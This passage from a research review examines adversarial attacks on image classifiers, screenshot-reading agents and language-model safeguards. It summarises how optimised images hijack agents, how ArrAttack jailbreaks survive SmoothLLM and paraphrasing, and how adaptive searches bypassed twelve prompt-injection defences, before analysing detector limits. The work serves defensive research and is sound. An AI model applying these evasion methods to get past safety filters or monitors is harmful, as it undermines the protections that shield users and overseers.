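Sitawarin and colleagues then tuned their own version of the defence to be as strong as possible, using only transformations with exact gradients. The table shows its accuracy under different attacks.

| Attack | Imagenette, changes up to 16/255 | CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 |
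|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 81% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with EOT | 85% | 61% |
| Original EOT | 71% | 34% |
| Improved EOT | 6% | 30% |

On Imagenette, a defender who tested only against the original EOT attack would have overestimated the classifier's accuracy under attack by more than a factor of ten. The classifier was difficult to attack mainly because different transformations gave conflicting gradients. The improved attack averaged the logits before computing the loss, and reused information from earlier steps so that the conflicts partly cancelled out.

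Combining transformations did make attacks require more computation. Ten steps are usually enough to attack an ordinary classifier, but this attack kept improving for more than 1,000. With ten samples at each step, that is about 1,000 times as much computation. But adversarially trained classifiers without random transformations were more accurate under attack, with accuracy of up to 37% on Imagenette and 47% on CIFAR-10.

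The third premise may partly hold on CIFAR-10, where the best attack failed on 30% of the images. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) cites a similar figure, 29%, for BaRT against another attack tailored to it. A better search might lower these figures, as it did on Imagenette.

An attack can also survive several transformations but fail on one. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) optimised images to survive five transformations. The images withstood JPEG compression, two kinds of smoothing and a method that removes fine variation, but not cropping and rescaling. EOT had already defeated cropping when it was the only transformation, so the failure may come from requiring one image to survive all five. If a detector takes the largest of several scores, one such failure is enough to raise an alarm.

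### Images built for agents that read screenshots

Some AI agents operate a computer by taking screenshots and choosing where to click and what to type. An attacker can post an image online and wait for an agent to see it, but can't control what else is on the screen or how the agent processes the image. The attack therefore has to withstand changes in both to work at all.

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) built such images for agents that use Llama 3.2 Vision models. Each image covered about a seventh of the screen, in either a desktop background or a social media post. The attack had to survive rounding to whole pixel values and the agent's resizing of each screenshot, for which the team used a smooth approximation. The table gives the number of optimisation steps.

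| What the image had to work with | Desktop background | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| One request and one screen | 600 | 3,000 |
| 12 requests and 12 screens, in any combination | 20,000 | 28,000 |
| The same, on three models | 74,000 | not tested |

The images in the first row always worked on the screen they were made for, and often worked with new requests. They never worked on new screens, where icons had moved or the feed showed different posts. A detector could have exposed them by rearranging the screen slightly and running the agent again.

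The images in the second row still worked after such changes. With requests and screens that the optimisation had not used, they succeeded every time at temperature 0 and 75–90% of the time at temperature 1. Each optimisation step used eight combinations of request and screen instead of one, so the optimisation took about 270 times as much computation for the desktop image and 75 times as much for the post.

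The increase is large, but it starts from a small amount of computation. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026), which describes an attack on the long-term memory of agents that handle images, altering one picture took 10 to 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. With 100 times as much computation, it would take only about a day on that card.

The image optimised for three models did not work on a fourth from the same family. An attacker without a model's weights may therefore find it much harder to build a stable image. But the attacker needs only one such image, and many agents may process it. Aichberger and colleagues calculate that if agents had hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of systems.

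They suggest random cropping, recompression and blurring as defences, but tested none of them, and warn that these could also make the agent worse at reading the screen. Recompression is worth testing because very light compression stopped nearly all the optimised jailbreak images in *Seeing No Evil*. The test would have to include images optimised to survive compression, because an attacker could optimise for it in the same way as for resizing.

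### Jailbreaks trained to survive alteration

For text, attackers can train a language model to write jailbreaks that tend to survive alteration. In *One Model Transfer to All*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with ArrAttack, which rewords harmful requests in fluent language. They chose its training examples partly by how well each was likely to withstand random edits.

ArrAttack was tested on three small open models against two defences: SmoothLLM, which makes random character changes, and a defence that paraphrases the prompt. The two figures in each cell are attack success rates according to two automated judges, a small specialised model and GPT-4.

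| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 94% / 82% | 34% / 10% | 58% / 31% |
| Vicuna 7B | 98% / 88% | 68% / 46% | 67% / 54% |
| Guanaco 7B | 99% / 95% | 76% / 45% | 85% / 74% |

AmpleGCG, which adds gibberish suffixes, did almost as well as ArrAttack on the undefended models. Against SmoothLLM its success rate was at most 7%.

Selecting for stability made the attack clearly more successful. According to the first judge, a simpler version without this selection or a trained writer succeeded against SmoothLLM 16% of the time on Llama 2, 28% on Vicuna and 29% on Guanaco, about half the full attack's rate or less. Although the selection relied on examples tested only with random edits on Llama 2, ArrAttack also did better than the simpler version against paraphrasing and on the other two models.

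However, the defences stopped many attacks, especially on Llama 2. In the table, a request counts as broken if any of up to 50 attempts succeeded, or up to 200 on Llama 2, so the success rate for a single prompt was much lower than the rates shown.

A prompt that beats SmoothLLM's vote could still be caught by a detector like JailGuard, because a single refusal can be enough to trigger the detector. Li, Liu and colleagues did not test a detector of this kind. An attacker could respond by selecting prompts that work on every copy, but these would be rarer.

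Training the model that predicts stability took about five hours on one data-centre graphics chip. The attacker can then reuse it for any number of requests, so training adds little computation per attack.

### Twelve defences and one comparison of runs

The October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues is the broadest test of adaptive attacks on language model defences. The team searched for attacks by following gradients, training a model with reinforcement learning to write them, repeatedly varying the best attempts so far, and running a competition with more than 500 human participants. The automated searches proposed attacks, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next attempts.

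The table groups the 12 defences by how they work.

| Defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks | Compares model runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Special prompts: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% | No |
| Training on attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% | No |
| Filters: Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Above 90% | No |
| Filter: PIGuard | 71% | No |
| Secret test: Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case | No |
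| Secret test: MELON | 76–95% | Yes |

Eleven of the 12 therefore do not compare runs of the model. Data Sentinel comes closest. It runs a model on the suspicious text and checks whether the text stops the model from repeating a secret word, but this is a single run with a known correct answer.

MELON is the only one of these defences that compares two runs. It checks whether an agent's actions are unusually stable with and without the user's task. When the attacker didn't know about the defence, the search still defeated it 76% of the time, because some of the injections happened to work only when the user's real task was present. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, the search quickly found injections that behaved differently in the second run, and success rose to 95%.

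That trick would not help against an instability detector, which would flag the difference. The study did not test JailGuard, SmoothLLM or Gradient Cuff, so its success rates are not direct evidence about them. An attacker who can measure a detector's score could still use the study's search method, with the score as feedback. The team did this with the filters, giving the search each filter's confidence as well as its decision.

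The study also shows that attacks on text are less automatic than attacks on images. Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and recommend the other methods. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

### The case for raising the attacker's cost

Researchers who break defences usually give a defence little credit for slowing an attacker down. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner write that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second, if the attacks are equally successful. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has plentiful computing power, and do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics chips can overcome it in a day. These standards are sensible for deciding whether a defence can be broken, but a company also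 has to care about how often it will be broken.

Most attackers will not run a large optimisation. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, as one part of a broader defence. The same is true of an instability detector if it raises few enough false alarms and uses little enough compute.

Limiting queries can help against attackers who don't have the model's weights, because they have to learn from its responses. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) added random noise inside a text classifier and tested attacks that average over it. The averaging used so many queries that these attacks did worse than ordinary ones within the same limit. With ten times as many queries, they reduced the classifier's accuracy further, so the defence depended on the limit.

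A defender can also look for an attacker's repeated attempts to find an input that works. Suppose an attacker needs 50 attempts, and the detector flags 30% of them but only 5% of ordinary prompts. Blocking any account with at least eight flags in 50 prompts would stop about 99% of such attackers and block only 0.3% of ordinary users. So a detector that is too weak to judge one prompt can still be useful over many. However, this calculation assumes that flags are independent, and programmers and others who regularly send unstable inputs would be blocked much more often.

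Attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts or search for a working prompt on another model. Li, Liu and colleagues took 50 jailbreaks that had worked on Llama 2 and tried them on other models without added defences. The jailbreaks worked 74% of the time on GPT-4 and 40% on Claude 3, both leading models in early 2024. An attacker who prepares a prompt this way may need only a few queries to the target, too few to reach a query limit or produce a pattern of flags.

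## Whether a dependable detector is possible

Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and concluded that no known property separates adversarial examples from ordinary images, but someone might still find such a property. Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) that anyone with a detector that works against every change up to size ε could use it to build a classifier that is right under every change up to ε/2. Researchers have found such classifiers very hard to build, so a dependable detector should be hard to build too.

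### Turning a detector into a classifier

In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an ordinary image x if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts x and labels it correctly.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every image within distance ε of x.

The distance can be any measure for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, such as L2 or L∞.

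Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, producing z. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it rejects z, search all the images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If no such image exists, guess.

If the detector is robust on x, this procedure always gives the right label. The search always finds an accepted image, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different accepted image, z′, before it finds x, but z′ is within ε/2 of z and z is within ε/2 of x, so z′ is within ε of x. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts in that range, so the label of z′ is right, as is the label of z if the detector accepts it in step 1.

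Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

False positives matter because the proof needs the detector to accept x. If it wrongly rejects x, the search may find nothing, or only images with the wrong label. Without this condition, a detector that rejected everything would count as perfect. Papers usually report false positives and missed attacks separately, so Tramèr combines them into a lower limit on the share of images for which the detector is robust:

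robust share ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error rate on ordinary images)

For example, if the rates are 5% for false positives, 10% for missed attacks and 5% for ordinary errors, the share of images is at least 80%. The true share may be higher, because the formula subtracts an image twice if it fails in two ways.

### An instability test that checks every change

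Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a defender can turn a classifier robust to changes of ε/2 into a detector for changes up to ε. The detector checks every image within ε/2 of the input and rejects the input if any of them gets a different label. This is an instability test that uses the worst possible transformation instead of a random one.

Suppose the classifier mislabels an attacked image z within ε of x, and this detector accepts z. The classifier must then give the same wrong label to every image within ε/2 of z, including the one halfway between z and x. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so the detector cannot accept z.

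The guarantee depends on the classifier. The test rejects every ordinary image that has a differently labelled neighbour, so it accepts only images on which the classifier is already robust. With an undefended classifier, it would reject almost every image. Detectors that add random noise avoid this problem by checking only a small sample of the possible changes, but they lose the guarantee.

### Checking published claims

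Tramèr imagines two claims about CIFAR-10. One team reports a classifier that is 90% accurate under changes of up to 4/255, and another reports a detector that is robust on 90% of images under changes of up to 8/255. Experts would doubt the classifier, because the best one at the time reached about 79%. The detector deserves the same doubt, because it would imply a classifier just as good.

The check requires current records for classifiers, which RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures with AutoAttack. The table shows the top results, as listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), and the size of change at which to compare a detector with them.

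| Dataset | Change allowed | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Compare with detectors at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 16/255 |
| ImageNet | L∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8/255 |

The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, but the ImageNet figure still seems to be current. In November 2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues) described a group of ImageNet classifiers as state of the art. The best of them had 62.3% accuracy under the same limit.

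The check can be applied to the log-odds test by Roth and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, their best network had 0.2% false positives, 0.9% missed attacks and 3.8% errors on ordinary images. If those rates held against every attack, the detector would be robust on at least 95.1% of images, which implies a classifier that is 95.1% accurate under changes of up to 4/255. That is higher than the 93.6% accuracy that the top classifier Bunzel reports reaches without an attack. Bunzel gives no record for 4/255, but the top classifier's accuracy there must lie between that 93.6% and its 75.3% at 8/255.

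Roth and colleagues tested their detector on attacks that were too weak, as later attacks that it almost never caught showed. If its original results had held up, they would have amounted to a breakthrough in classification that Roth and colleagues had not noticed.

A claim can also pass the check and still be wrong. Against their own adaptive attack, Roth and colleagues reported 71.4% detection and 4.5% false positives, which implies a classifier with about 63% accuracy at 4/255. Tramèr estimates 66% for this detector. The best classifier of the time achieved 79%, so neither figure looks suspicious, yet the same later attacks defeated the detector.

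Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied a classifier better than any then known. One was feature squeezing, whose ImageNet results implied at least 67% accuracy under L2 changes of up to 0.5, where the best classifier reached 54%. The margin was much smaller for the pair of checks by Yu and colleagues, whose results implied 7% accuracy, compared with 5% for the best classifier.

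Raghuram and colleagues' claim of good detection on MNIST for L2 changes of up to 8.9 was impossible, because 8.9 is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large can often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which is indistinguishable from a normal input.

Accuracy on attacked images may also have a limit well below 100%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, predict that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 8/255 will level off near 90%, however large the models and datasets become. In a small study, they estimated that people would also score about 90%, because roughly one in ten attacked images no longer looks like its original class. A claim that a detector exceeds 90% at 16/255 therefore implies a classifier that outperforms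 people. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even reaching the human level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics chips, so a simple filter is unlikely to achieve it.

### Detectors with certificates

For each image it covers, a certified detector comes with a proof that every change within the budget leads to either the right label or a rejection. No future attack within the budget can overturn such a result, so certified results are a good way to check whether detection has a real advantage over classification.

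Tramèr found almost no gap between detectors and classifiers beyond the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a 2021 detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues had certificates for 37% of images at 8/255, and a certified classifier from 2020 had them for 39% at 4/255. The detector covered 32% at 16/255, and the classifier covered 33% at 8/255. The match is suggestive, but the theorem does not require it. With unlimited computation, a defender could certify any robust classifier by checking every possible change, so a slow classifier with much better certificates would not be surprising.

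These certificates cover less than half as many images as the best uncertified classifiers get right under attack. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, improved the trade-off between certified and ordinary accuracy by giving the network several rejection classes instead of one. Adding the classes alone could make the model degenerate, so they trained it to use all of them. Randomised smoothing certifies only the result of its vote, not detection.

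### When rejecting an input has a cost

Under Tramèr's definition, rejecting an altered image counts as a success, however small the alteration. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that rejecting slightly altered images can cause practical problems. For example, if a self-driving car rejects a speed limit sign because of a trivial change, a person may have to take over.

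They give the example of CCAT, a detector that rejects images when the classifier's confidence is low. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, it was robust on 75.5% of images by Tramèr's definition, and it rejected only 1.8% of unaltered images. But for 99.3% of the images, some change of 0.02 or less per pixel made CCAT reject the image, so an attacker could easily get a digit rejected, though not easily misread.

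Chen and colleagues therefore make rejection more costly for smaller changes. Suppose the system must correctly label every change up to a fraction α of the budget ε, and may reject only larger ones. For two classes, their theorem shows that a defender can build such a system from a classifier that is robust up to

(1 + α) × ε/2

With α = 0, the classifier has to withstand changes of ε/2, as in Tramèr's result. With α = 0.5, it has to withstand changes of 0.75ε, so being allowed to reject inputs increases the budget by only a third, instead of doubling it as at α = 0. With α = 1, being allowed to reject inputs gives no advantage.

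They also built a practical detector that combines adversarial training with a check that the prediction stays consistent under small changes. This check approximates the worst-case instability test. Under strong adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, the detector reduced the combined loss from errors and rejections by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods. An instability test can therefore help when the classifier is already fairly robust, although the evidence comes from testing against attacks, not from a proof.

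### Where detection is easier

Detection can have a larger advantage if the attacker is limited in a different way. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Balcan and colleagues about an attacker who can change an input only along randomly chosen directions. Every classifier that must give an answer is vulnerable to this attacker, but one that may decline to answer can be safe, for example by rejecting inputs too far from any training example. This is consistent with Tramèr's theorem, which assumes an attacker who can move an input in any direction but only a limited distance.

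The defender can also gain by seeing the unlabeled test inputs before choosing a model. In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some problems, combining this with rejection gives guarantees that neither gives alone, even against changes of any size. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that their method did poorly in practice against strong attacks on deep networks.

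Palumbo and colleagues studied limited changes instead and used Tramèr's construction to design a new defence. On CIFAR-10, it was robust on 73.9% of images against changes of up to 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier classifier they cite. However, their defence could reject attacked images, while the classifier had to label them. By Tramèr's argument, it is fairer to compare the defence with ordinary classifiers at 4/255, where they had already reached 79%.

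### Computation

The search in Tramèr's construction is far too slow to run. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can move by up to four levels in either direction, the search would have to check 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, pictures. The proof shows only that a fast, dependable detector could be turned into a robust but very slow classifier, so it does not rule out such a detector.

Tramèr argues that even a slow robust classifier would be surprising, because the main obstacle seems to be a lack of data, not computation. Adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of its CIFAR-10 training images and still fail on new ones, and the reduction, which builds a robust classifier from a detector, uses no extra training data. The argument is plausible but unproven. Cryptographers have designed artificial tasks for which learning a robust classifier is possible but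 computationally hard, and for those tasks the reduction cannot show that detection is also hard.

In later work, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model published in advance. Tramèr's slow classifier does all its extra computation after seeing the input, so its existence might be less surprising than Tramèr suggests.

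### Attacks without a measure of size

The theorem covers only changes within a fixed budget, and a classifier's robustness within a budget guarantees little about other images. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to create pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, no better than chance, while the majority view of other people predicted those choices at least 85% of the time.

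The size of some attacks cannot be treated as a distance. Researchers usually measure an adversarial patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, by the number of neighbouring pixels it covers. Two small patches at opposite corners of a picture do not combine into one patch of twice the size, so the step in the proof that adds two distances fails.

Jailbreaks fit the theorem's assumptions less well. The number of changed characters is a valid distance between two texts, so the check could apply to a claim that a detector catches every attack within, say, 20 edits. But jailbreakers face no such limit, and there may be no harmless original for the search to find. The reduction therefore can't be used to judge the detection rates reported for JailGuard or Gradient Cuff.

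Ball and Gluch (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, avoid the problem by not measuring size. They prove that for some language models, an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. They also describe a natural setting in which filtering the model's outputs is computationally intractable. They prove that such models exist, but not that any chatbot in use is one of them.
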